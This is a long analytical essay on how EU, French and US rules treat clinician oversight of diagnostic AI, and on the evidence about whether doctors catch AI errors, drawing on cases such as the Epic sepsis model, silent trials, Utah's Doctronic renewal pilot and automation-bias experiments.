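The AI Act divides human oversight of a high-risk system between the company that makes it and the deployer that uses it. The Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if the EU's medical device rules require an outside body to assess it before sale, and this covers most diagnostic software. Hospitals and private ophthalmologists both count as deployers.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The maker must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in proportion to its risks, its autonomy and the setting. The maker can build some safeguards into the product and leave others for the deployer to put in place. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

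- understand its capacities and limits and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system.

For the retina program, this might mean a screen that shows the photograph beside the result, a warning when the picture is too blurred to read, and a way for the doctor to record a different diagnosis. The second item on the list is an odd design requirement, since people who know about automation bias can still suffer from it. Under the article, the maker doesn't have to show that doctors who use the program catch its errors.

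Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys a system must use it according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who would get into trouble for overriding the program lacks authority, and one with four minutes per patient arguably lacks support. The hospital must also monitor how the system works, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health. In a one-doctor practice, the ophthalmologist assigns oversight to herself, so nobody else there can notice if she stops checking the system.

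Article 14 of the Act requires a stricter human check for remote biometric identification. When a system finds a match, two competent people must separately verify it before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The drafters did not extend this rule to medicine. A second reader for every retinal photograph would be expensive and would take up much of the time the program is meant to save.

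None of this binds the eye clinic yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted in the summer of 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. For software classed as a medical device, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Clubic, a year later than the Act originally provided. The rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to the high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, which include triaging emergency patients. The rules for devices may change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a separate revision of the medical device rules, to move devices into the part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. If legislators agree, the requirements of Articles 14 and 26 will bind the ophthalmologist only to the extent that device law repeats them.

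Gruson treated Article 14 and human warranty as equivalent, which suggested that the article enacts human warranty. He has a point about timing, because the maker has to plan for supervision before sale and the deployer has to supervise afterwards, which roughly matches his "upstream" and "downstream". Monitoring under Article 26 could also be a periodic case review, and six months of logs would cover two meetings of a panel that met every three months.

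But Articles 14 and 26 do not require evaluation by patients, which the WHO's version of human warranty treats as essential. The Act is closer to this section's view, in which trained people with authority watch the tool and can overrule it. The Act does require that people be told when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, and it gives them a right to an explanation of the decision. But both rules apply only to the uses the Act lists by purpose, not to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A French patient would therefore depend on article L. 4001-3 to be told about the retina program. In a leaflet, HAS (2026) informs patients of that duty and encourages them to bring answers from their own AI searches to a professional, who can confirm or correct them.

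Under data-protection law, a doctor's signature may not be enough to make a diagnosis a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. The case was about loans, and a doctor who examines a patient does far more than a bank clerk who reads a score. But the court considered what the human contributed and gave little weight to a human's presence, so its reasoning could also apply to an ophthalmologist who accepts every result unread.

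### How American law uses the clinician's review

In Europe the doctor's check comes on top of the CE mark. American law sometimes lets it replace the regulator's review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the doctor's ability to check it is one of the conditions. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic device.
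2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them to decide about an individual patient.

The retina program fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, so it needs Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorisation even if a doctor could easily check it. A program that uses a diabetic patient's blood results to suggest a drug could qualify, especially if it showed those results and the relevant guideline passage. The doctor could then follow the reasoning and reject the suggestion if, say, the kidney test was a year old.

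Independent review is harder to define for a program that learned its suggestions from a million records. In its September 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended that makers describe in plain language the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, and point out missing or unusual information about the patient. Such a description helps a doctor decide whether to trust the program in general, but it may not explain why the program suggested a particular drug for a particular patient, which she would need to know to find a mistake in that case.

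In its 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that doctors are more likely to rely too heavily on software (automation bias) when it gives one specific answer instead of a set of options, or when they have little time. It therefore excluded software for such uses from the exemption. In January 2026 the agency issued revised guidance that relaxed its position on single answers. Where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives just that one, provided the software meets the other criteria. There is a sensible argument for this, since adding bad options to a list would not help anyone. But a single answer is also the easiest to accept without thinking, and under the exemption no regulator has tested the software first.

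The wording of the fourth criterion adds to the difficulty because it concerns what the software is *intended* to allow. A maker can satisfy it with a clear screen and good documentation even if most doctors never open the explanation. The exemption removes the regulator's check on the grounds that doctors can review the software's output, so its safety depends on whether they regularly do.

American regulators do not always require a clinician's check. The retinopathy software that Gruson mentioned to the deputies, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, gives a screening result without a clinician having to interpret the image. The FDA relied on a clinical study of the software's accuracy. A primary-care clinic with no eye specialist can use the software to decide whom to refer. Requiring an ophthalmologist to confirm each result would have defeated the purpose, because the software was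 meant for patients who weren't seeing one.

### Having the last word and catching the error

In a January 2023 joint opinion on AI in medical diagnosis, France's national ethics committee and its sister committee for digital ethics identified a limit to all these rules. They held that human control is required but may not remove uncertainty. For example, if the retina program reports early disease and the ophthalmologist sees a healthy eye, one of them is wrong, and her right to overrule the program does not help her determine which. She may have noticed that a speck of dust on the lens explains the result, or she may have missed a tiny swelling of a blood vessel that the program detected.

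Supporters of the clinician's role often defend two claims without separating them. The first is that a doctor should have the authority to decide, and the second is that she will detect the tool's errors. The arguments from accountability and from the patient's wishes support the first claim. They hold even for a tool that is more accurate than most doctors, since patients may still want a person to discuss the options with them and take responsibility for the advice. The second claim is about the doctor's performance, and whether it is true could depend on the tool and on how long she has been working that day.

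The rules mostly give doctors authority over AI systems. Article 14 requires that doctors be able to override a system, and HAS and CNIL require that they validate decisions. Entrevue's *Consultation médicale et intelligence artificielle* describes the French position similarly, with the doctor making the final decision and remaining responsible for interpreting the results. Legislation can't ensure that a tired doctor sees a haemorrhage, and the danger is that a hospital will treat the doctor's authority as proof that errors are detected and do less testing of its own.

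The rules also require training, access to data and explanations, which should make errors easier to find. A doctor who can see the photograph is much better placed to spot a mistake than one who sees only "no disease". Even if the ophthalmologist catches only some of the program's misses, those patients get treated in time, which wouldn't have happened through a panel or last year's accuracy study alone. So the clinician's check has value even if it's unreliable. It becomes harmful when it replaces other checks, or when doctors overrule correct results more often than wrong ones.

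French legislators will have a chance to be more specific, because the 2021 law requires Parliament to re-examine it within seven years. A synthesis of the public consultation on bioethics came out in July 2026. Legislators could address whether a doctor should form her own opinion before she sees the tool's answer, which neither article L. 4001-3 nor Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act specify. If the ophthalmologist recorded her reading of the photograph first, she would bring a separate judgement to the case, and the clinic would have a record of every disagreement. She would also spend longer on each patient, and a clinic that bought the program to shorten its waiting list might not accept the delay.

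## The case for measured testing over human review

Some researchers would rely mainly on the retina program's measured performance, including its error rate, rather than on a doctor's sign-off. They accept that a doctor may need the authority to decide, but they doubt that she will detect the program's errors.

### Why people may be a weak safeguard

Ben Green made the general argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). After governments' use of algorithms caused serious injustices, legislators began to require that a person keep some control over the final decision. Green sorted the resulting policies into those that restrict decisions a machine makes alone, those that require that an official be free to overrule the machine, and those that ask for "meaningful" human involvement. All three assume that officials can tell when the algorithm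 is wrong, but Green concluded from research on people working with algorithms that they usually can't.

He also thought such rules could do harm. If the law requires an official's approval, an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and answer critics by pointing to the official. At the eye clinic, the maker might blame the ophthalmologist for whatever the program misses. Green wanted agencies to show that their proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. In medicine, that would mean testing the doctor and the program together. But Green was writing about government, and an ophthalmologist can check the program's result by dilating the pupil and examining the eye herself, while a judge has no similar way to check a risk score.

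In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, a 2024 commentary in the medical journal JAMA, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter applied a similar argument to health care. They wrote that clinicians' vigilance is an unreliable way for hospitals to keep AI safe, because people make mistakes. But they also suggested ways to design tools so that vigilance works better, so they wanted to keep the doctor's check but rely on it less.

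One reason for their worry is that vigilance tends to fall when a tool rarely errs, as AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, explains. If the retina program is wrong about one eye in 200 and the ophthalmologist checks forty eyes a day, she'll see about one error a week, among some 200 results. As the program improves, her check becomes more tedious and probably less effective. Only experiments with clinicians can show how large this effect is.

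Even a doctor who spots an error may hesitate to act. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an AI tool that flags a cyst on a thyroid scan as highly suspicious when the endocrinologist sees that it is harmless. If she accepts the result, the patient may get needless and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon objects that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

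According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price thinks health care is too rushed for careful oversight, especially where money is short. For now, he would give clinicians narrow, clearly defined oversight tasks, with training and support. In the long run, he wants regulators to evaluate some tools as independent products that can work without constant supervision. This matters for access because a tool that is safe only when a specialist watches it can't do much for a clinic that has no specialist.

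Supporters of human review reply that a test covers only the cases its designers included. If one retinal photograph in 5,000 shows a tumour, a test on 2,000 photographs will probably contain none, and the program will then get the same score whether or not it can recognise one. An ophthalmologist who has never seen such a tumour has at least read about them. Testers can collect rare cases on purpose, but only the kinds they have thought of.

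Test results from one hospital may also be a poor guide to how a tool will perform in another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a sepsis prediction tool worked less well in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Advocates of testing can answer this objection better than the one about rare cases, because a hospital can test the tool repeatedly on its own patients.

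### From stored photographs to routine care

Two guidelines describe much of what this testing involves. Karim Lekadir and colleagues published FUTURE-AI in 2025, a consensus among 117 experts from 50 countries. Its thirty recommendations cover a tool's whole life under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Baptiste Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI in 2022, a reporting guideline for the stage when clinicians first use a tool with patients. A full programme for the retina software would have five steps.

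The first step is external validation. Researchers run the program on photographs from hospitals that played no part in its development, and compare its results with reference answers. They usually report its sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it flags) and its specificity (the share of healthy eyes it clears). People have to produce the reference answers. For instance, two specialists might label each photograph separately, with a third settling disagreements.

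People also have to choose an acceptable miss rate. A lower threshold for flagging a patient catches more disease but sends more healthy people to a specialist. No statistic can determine how many needless appointments are justified to save one person's sight, and patients have a good claim to help decide.

In a silent trial, the clinic runs the program on live patient data but hides its output from the clinicians giving care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) showed why a model that does well on stored data can still need this test. The team had built a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which babies with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. The model's AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed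 one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On images held back from the original data, its AUC was 0.90.

From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients. The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for the side of the affected kidney barely helped. Most of the drop came from the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 on a further group of patients. The silent trial revealed the fault before anyone could act on the model's results, although any doctor would soon have noticed a tool that flagged everybody.

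In Toronto, clinicians agreed to aim for 90% sensitivity because they considered a missed obstruction worse than a false alarm. Families answered a questionnaire about AI in their care, which showed that they poorly understood how doctors would use the model. Patient representatives also helped assess the software. This involvement is close to what the WHO means by human warranty upstream of the algorithm, with a numerical target added.

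The Toronto figures also support the objection about rare cases. In the last test, the model had a sensitivity of 100% for girls and for children with both kidneys swollen. But the test included only six obstructed kidneys from girls and one from a child with swelling on both sides.

The practice of silent trials is still uneven. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the tool's outputs against what clinicians had established about the same patients, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) see silent trials as a source of the local evidence that hospitals lack. McCradden leads a project that is writing guidance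 for silent trials, and she said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that she would like the trials to become mandatory.

A silent trial can't show how doctors will react to the program, because they don't see its results. Early live evaluation can, because a few clinicians use the tool with real patients while researchers watch closely. DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report who the users were, how they were trained, how the tool fitted into their work, when they departed from its recommendations and what errors occurred. At the eye clinic, researchers could measure how well doctors check the program, and might find that those with a full waiting room stop enlarging the photographs. DECIDE-AI tells researchers what to report but leaves others to decide which results are good enough.

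A randomised trial then tests whether patients are better off. Researchers randomly assign patients or clinics to the program or to ordinary care, then compare, for example, how many people in each group receive treatment in time. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 such trials in 2024 and found that 81% had positive primary results. That figure is encouraging but probably too high, since researchers and makers have less reason to publish failures. A positive result can also mean only that doctors found more disease, which doesn't necessarily improve anyone's health. Trial designers choose the main outcome, and patients might choose a different one.

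The last step is monitoring, which continues for as long as the clinic uses the program. Each month the clinic could record the share of eyes flagged, the share of results doctors overrode, and any disease later found in eyes the program had cleared. If the share flagged doubled in the week a new camera arrived, someone would need to investigate why and perhaps stop using the program. Experts at a JAMA summit called for something similar to the surveillance of drugs after sale, tracking benefits as well as harms (Stanford Medicine, 2025).

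Hospitals seem to be weakest at this last step. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found many proposals for who should own a tool, receive reports about it and retire it, but little direct evidence on how organisations do these things. Supporters of measured testing criticise the French panels for publishing no results, but a milder version of that criticism applies to their own approach at this step.

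The two approaches overlap more than the debate suggests. FUTURE-AI asks developers to involve clinicians, patients and others throughout a tool's life, provide for human oversight and audit the tool periodically. The JAMA summit also called for involving patients and clinicians from conception onwards. The approaches differ mainly in what counts as passing. A panel can approve the retina program because its members are satisfied with the cases they have seen. In a measured test, people set the acceptable error rate beforehand, and the program fails if it exceeds that rate, even if the reviewers are satisfied with it.

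### A sepsis tool that hospitals used before testing

Sepsis occurs when the body damages its own organs in responding to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every fifteen minutes, and a high score triggers an alert.

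In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays there. At the alert threshold they used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of stays, and only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

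Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Malcom that the gap came from two choices Epic had made. It had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way can score well by detecting patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and dropped scores that came after a clinician had acted. Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on a different definition.

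Reviewing the alerts one by one would have exposed many false alarms but none of the missed cases, because a patient whom the model misses produces no alert for a doctor or panel to review. A random sample of thirty stays would have contained only about one missed case. Doctors still gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the missed patients, according to Healthcare Innovation. They did so by examining and treating those patients as they would have without the model, which is good evidence for keeping doctors attentive but not for relying on them to audit software.

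External validation, the first and cheapest step, would have caught the problem before any patient depended on the alerts, provided the testers questioned Epic's definition of sepsis. With the same labels, they might well have reproduced Epic's figures. Each hospital already held the records it needed. A silent trial with a sound definition would have worked too. Many hospitals appear to have done neither, since Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them internally.

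Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which a hospital can train on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. It still raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed in the next twelve hours.

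The new results also show that the right threshold varies by hospital. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left some patients out of the analysis, including 30% of those with sepsis at Michigan.

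Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the second version without showing clinicians its predictions before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was applied. Under the definition used to train the model, the best-balanced threshold caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. Hospital managers can use these figures to judge whether a ward has enough nurses to handle the alerts.

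Dutta and colleagues point out that good results in a silent trial don't establish that patients benefit. They found only one study suggesting that Epic's model had improved outcomes. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began, but the study compared patients before and after the change and identified them by billing codes. If staff had also started to record milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if care hadn't improved.

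Testers can also reach different verdicts on the same model by choosing different measures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, reports an AUC for the second version of 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when every prediction counts. The per-patient figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, and the per-prediction figure to a nurse who has to respond to each alert. Someone who understands the ward has to decide which measure matters, and should do so before seeing the results.

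The weak first version is still in use. In August 2025 Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were using it, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a later meta-analysis in which the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the new version, but it doesn't help patients in hospitals that still use the old one. Measured testing found the fault, but the researchers had no power to withdraw the tool, and a French panel would have had none either.

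### Tools that act without case-by-case review

If testing shows that a tool is accurate enough and the doctor's check adds little, a clinic could drop the check. The American retinopathy software from 2018, then called IDx-DR and now LumineticsCore, already works without a doctor's check.

Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the software before authorisation on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary-care sites. Expert readers supplied the reference answers from separate, more detailed images. The software's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 91%, above the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. People checked the software extensively before it went on sale. It still missed about one in eight people who had the disease, and no doctor would have reviewed those results.

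Many people with diabetes don't have their eyes examined at all. A program that misses one diseased eye in eight can therefore find more disease than referral to a specialist, if most of the patients referred never go. In a randomised trial that Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, all the young people offered the AI examination during a diabetes appointment completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. The program's miss rate would be hard to defend if every patient would otherwise have seen an ophthalmologist.

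This record covers only one product. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* compares the published evidence for eye-imaging tools on sale in Europe, Australia and America. LumineticsCore had a randomised trial, external validation in several countries and evidence collected after its release. The review found only retrospective studies and no external validation for OphtAI, another tool for diabetic eye disease, and no published evidence for a third, DeepDee. A regulator's decision to let one program act alone is therefore no reason to let its competitors do the same.

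Some UK hospitals use DERM, a tool from Skin Analytics, to sort patients whom a family doctor has referred urgently for suspected skin cancer. Staff take a magnified photograph of the lesion, and DERM classifies it. Where the hospital allows autonomous use, a patient whose lesion DERM classifies as benign can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist reviewing the photograph. In May 2025, NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments and technologies, recommended DERM for three years of use while hospitals gather more evidence.

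If DERM wrongly suspects cancer, a dermatologist sees the patient and can correct the mistake, but a patient whose melanoma it wrongly clears goes home reassured. Hospitals therefore need to follow up people the tool has cleared and look for later cancers. NICE also wanted better evidence on people with black or brown skin. Melanoma is uncommon in these patients, so even a large study may include very few cases, and high overall accuracy is weak evidence that the tool works well for them.

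Utah wants to remove the doctor's check in stages. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

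In the first phase, physicians review the renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. In the second, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, they review the decisions for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a physician throughout. Utah is therefore using case-by-case review temporarily, to measure the software. A periodic case review follows, without the patient members Gruson wanted.

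Accounts of the first phase differ on how many decisions physicians must review. Medical Economics (2026) reported that they must review the first 250 in each class of drug. If the figure is instead 250 patients in total, spread over 192 drugs, physicians may see only one or two renewals of many drugs before the advance review ends. Even if all 250 decisions were correct, the true rate of serious errors could still be about one in 80. Reviewing 250 in each class would provide much better evidence, particularly about the drugs that few people take.

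The first results came out in May 2026. TechTarget reported that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. So in six or seven of every hundred requests, the software recommended a renewal that the reviewing physician would not have approved as it stood. Some of those disagreements may have come from physicians' mistakes or preferences. But the physicians worked for Doctronic, and if they saw the software's recommendation before deciding, the 91% may be too high. The state has started an independent review.

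About three months into the pilot, the state office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the software, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The pilot was still in its first phase then, and also when Fierce Healthcare reported the May results. During that phase a physician had to authorise every renewal, so these findings can't yet show how safe it is to let the software renew prescriptions alone.

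In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether Doctronic's software should need access to the health record kept by the patient's usual doctor. The record might show a recent kidney problem that the patient forgot to mention. The office compared the advantages of access with the information that American clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is reasonable, since a busy doctor may not read the whole record either.

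Some of the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the pilot had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions* (2026). Green's proposal would have required the state to justify the pilot publicly before the first renewal. Doctors and patients could then have argued about how many renewals physicians should check, and what rate of disagreement should stop the software from moving to the next phase.

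## Whether clinicians catch the errors of AI tools

How often physicians in Utah's pilot disagreed with the software couldn't by itself show who was right. The three views first disagree about how well clinicians review AI output, and experiments in which researchers know the right answers now partly settle that question.

### When review lowers the error rate

Call the share of a tool's outputs that are wrong *e*. Reviewers correct a share *d* of those errors, and they wrongly overrule a share *f* of the outputs that were right. After review, the share of wrong results is:

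e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The part before the plus sign is the tool's errors that reviewers miss, and the part after it is the errors that reviewers add. Suppose, for illustration, that ophthalmologists correct 60% of the retina program's errors and wrongly overrule 2% of its correct results. The table gives the outcome for 1,000 eyes.

| Program's error rate | Errors before review | Errors doctors miss | Errors doctors add | Errors after review |
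|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

Review lowers a 5% error rate to 3.9% but raises a 1% rate to 2.4%, even when the same doctors work just as carefully, because a better program gives them fewer errors to correct and more correct results to change wrongly. Review reduces errors only when the program's error rate, e, is greater than f/(d + f), where d is the share of errors the doctors correct and f is the share of correct results they make wrong. Here that threshold is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%.

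The formula counts every error equally, though some matter far more than others. Suppose the program is wrong about 1% of eyes, and all of these errors are missed disease. In 1,000 eyes, the ophthalmologist catches six of the ten missed cases but sends about twenty healthy people for a needless appointment. The error rate has more than doubled, but many patients would accept this because losing an afternoon to an appointment is much less serious than losing their sight to untreated disease. Her review is much harder to defend if she instead wrongly clears eyes that the program was right to flag.

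The formula also treats d as fixed. If doctors pay less attention to a tool that rarely errs, as critics of clinician vigilance expect, d will fall as the tool improves. If d falls to 30%, the break-even error rate rises from about 3% to about 6%. d and f are probably linked too, because a doctor who distrusts the program is likely to catch more of its errors and also to reject more of its correct results. A hospital that reports only how many errors its doctors caught also needs to know how many correct results they rejected.

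### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure d only if they know which outputs are wrong, so most of them plant the errors themselves. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did this in 2023 with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and twelve of the other forty were wrong.

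*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

These figures give rough values for the formula. The very experienced readers corrected about 45% of the wrong suggestions but departed from about 18% of the correct ones. With 30% of suggestions wrong, about 29% of their ratings would be wrong, almost the same as if they had copied every suggestion. Inexperienced readers would get 38% wrong, so they would have done better by copying. The test was harsh, though, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader who rejected a wrong one could still choose another wrong one. The comparison also doesn't show how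 the radiologists would have rated the same twelve mammograms without a suggestion.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did include an unaided baseline in a trial that JAMA published the same year. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. Predictions from a standard AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions with a systematic bias lowered it by 11.3 points. So the clinicians followed enough of the bad advice to do worse than they would have done alone.

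False alarms can mislead readers too. In a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed twenty brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked aneurysms that did not exist, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the marks. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings either way. Experience seems to protect readers, though this comparison is small and Dratsch's most experienced radiologists still missed more than half of the wrong suggestions.

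Checking a language model's output is a different task, because the reviewer must examine a whole message and the error may be an omission. In 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area edit 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients, including four replies that contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous replies on average, and only one doctor corrected all four.

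Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors, which included a misspelt drug name and outdated advice on Covid vaccines. The other two were dangerous. One draft overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the twenty doctors flagged the error in the child's case. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited, and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. Neither account names the model that wrote the drafts.

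Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, some of whom might also have missed the ketoacidosis. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. These edits don't show that clinicians checked for omissions, because a doctor can shorten a draft and make its tone warmer without asking what is missing.

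Careful checking also uses up the time that the drafts are supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study in which researchers analysed 146,000 portal conversations between patients and their primary-care doctors and compared AI replies with real ones. They concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply. A hospital that counts on quick approvals to save time is therefore relying on its doctors not to check the drafts carefully.

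The most serious test of this kind involved diagnosis. From June to August 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, published as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Every doctor had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

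Doctors who had the error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who had the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the score covers all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three with good advice, the gap on the cases with flawed advice was about twice as large. Roughly 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so making the advice optional did not prevent its errors from lowering scores.

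But no group in the trial worked without AI. Part of the 14-point difference is help the second group never received, and only the rest is damage from following bad advice. The researchers also made half of that group's recommendations wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. The trial is good evidence that trained doctors often accept wrong answers from a language model, but it cannot show that doctors do worse overall with such a tool than without one.

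### Overruling advice that was right

The formula's other unknown, f, has received less attention, perhaps because a doctor who rejects good advice looks independent. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. If doctors had caught errors and accepted correct results, the teams would have done better. The article attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to override a machine's advice even when told it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on algorithm aversion found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

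Doctors can therefore trust AI tools too much or too little, and a 2024 multi-society statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warned radiologists about both. Experience may raise both d and f. A senior ophthalmologist is better at spotting the retina program's mistakes, but may also be more willing to dismiss a correct warning because she sees nothing wrong.

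*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did significantly better than the doctors using it. One proposed explanation is that the doctors lacked practice in writing prompts.

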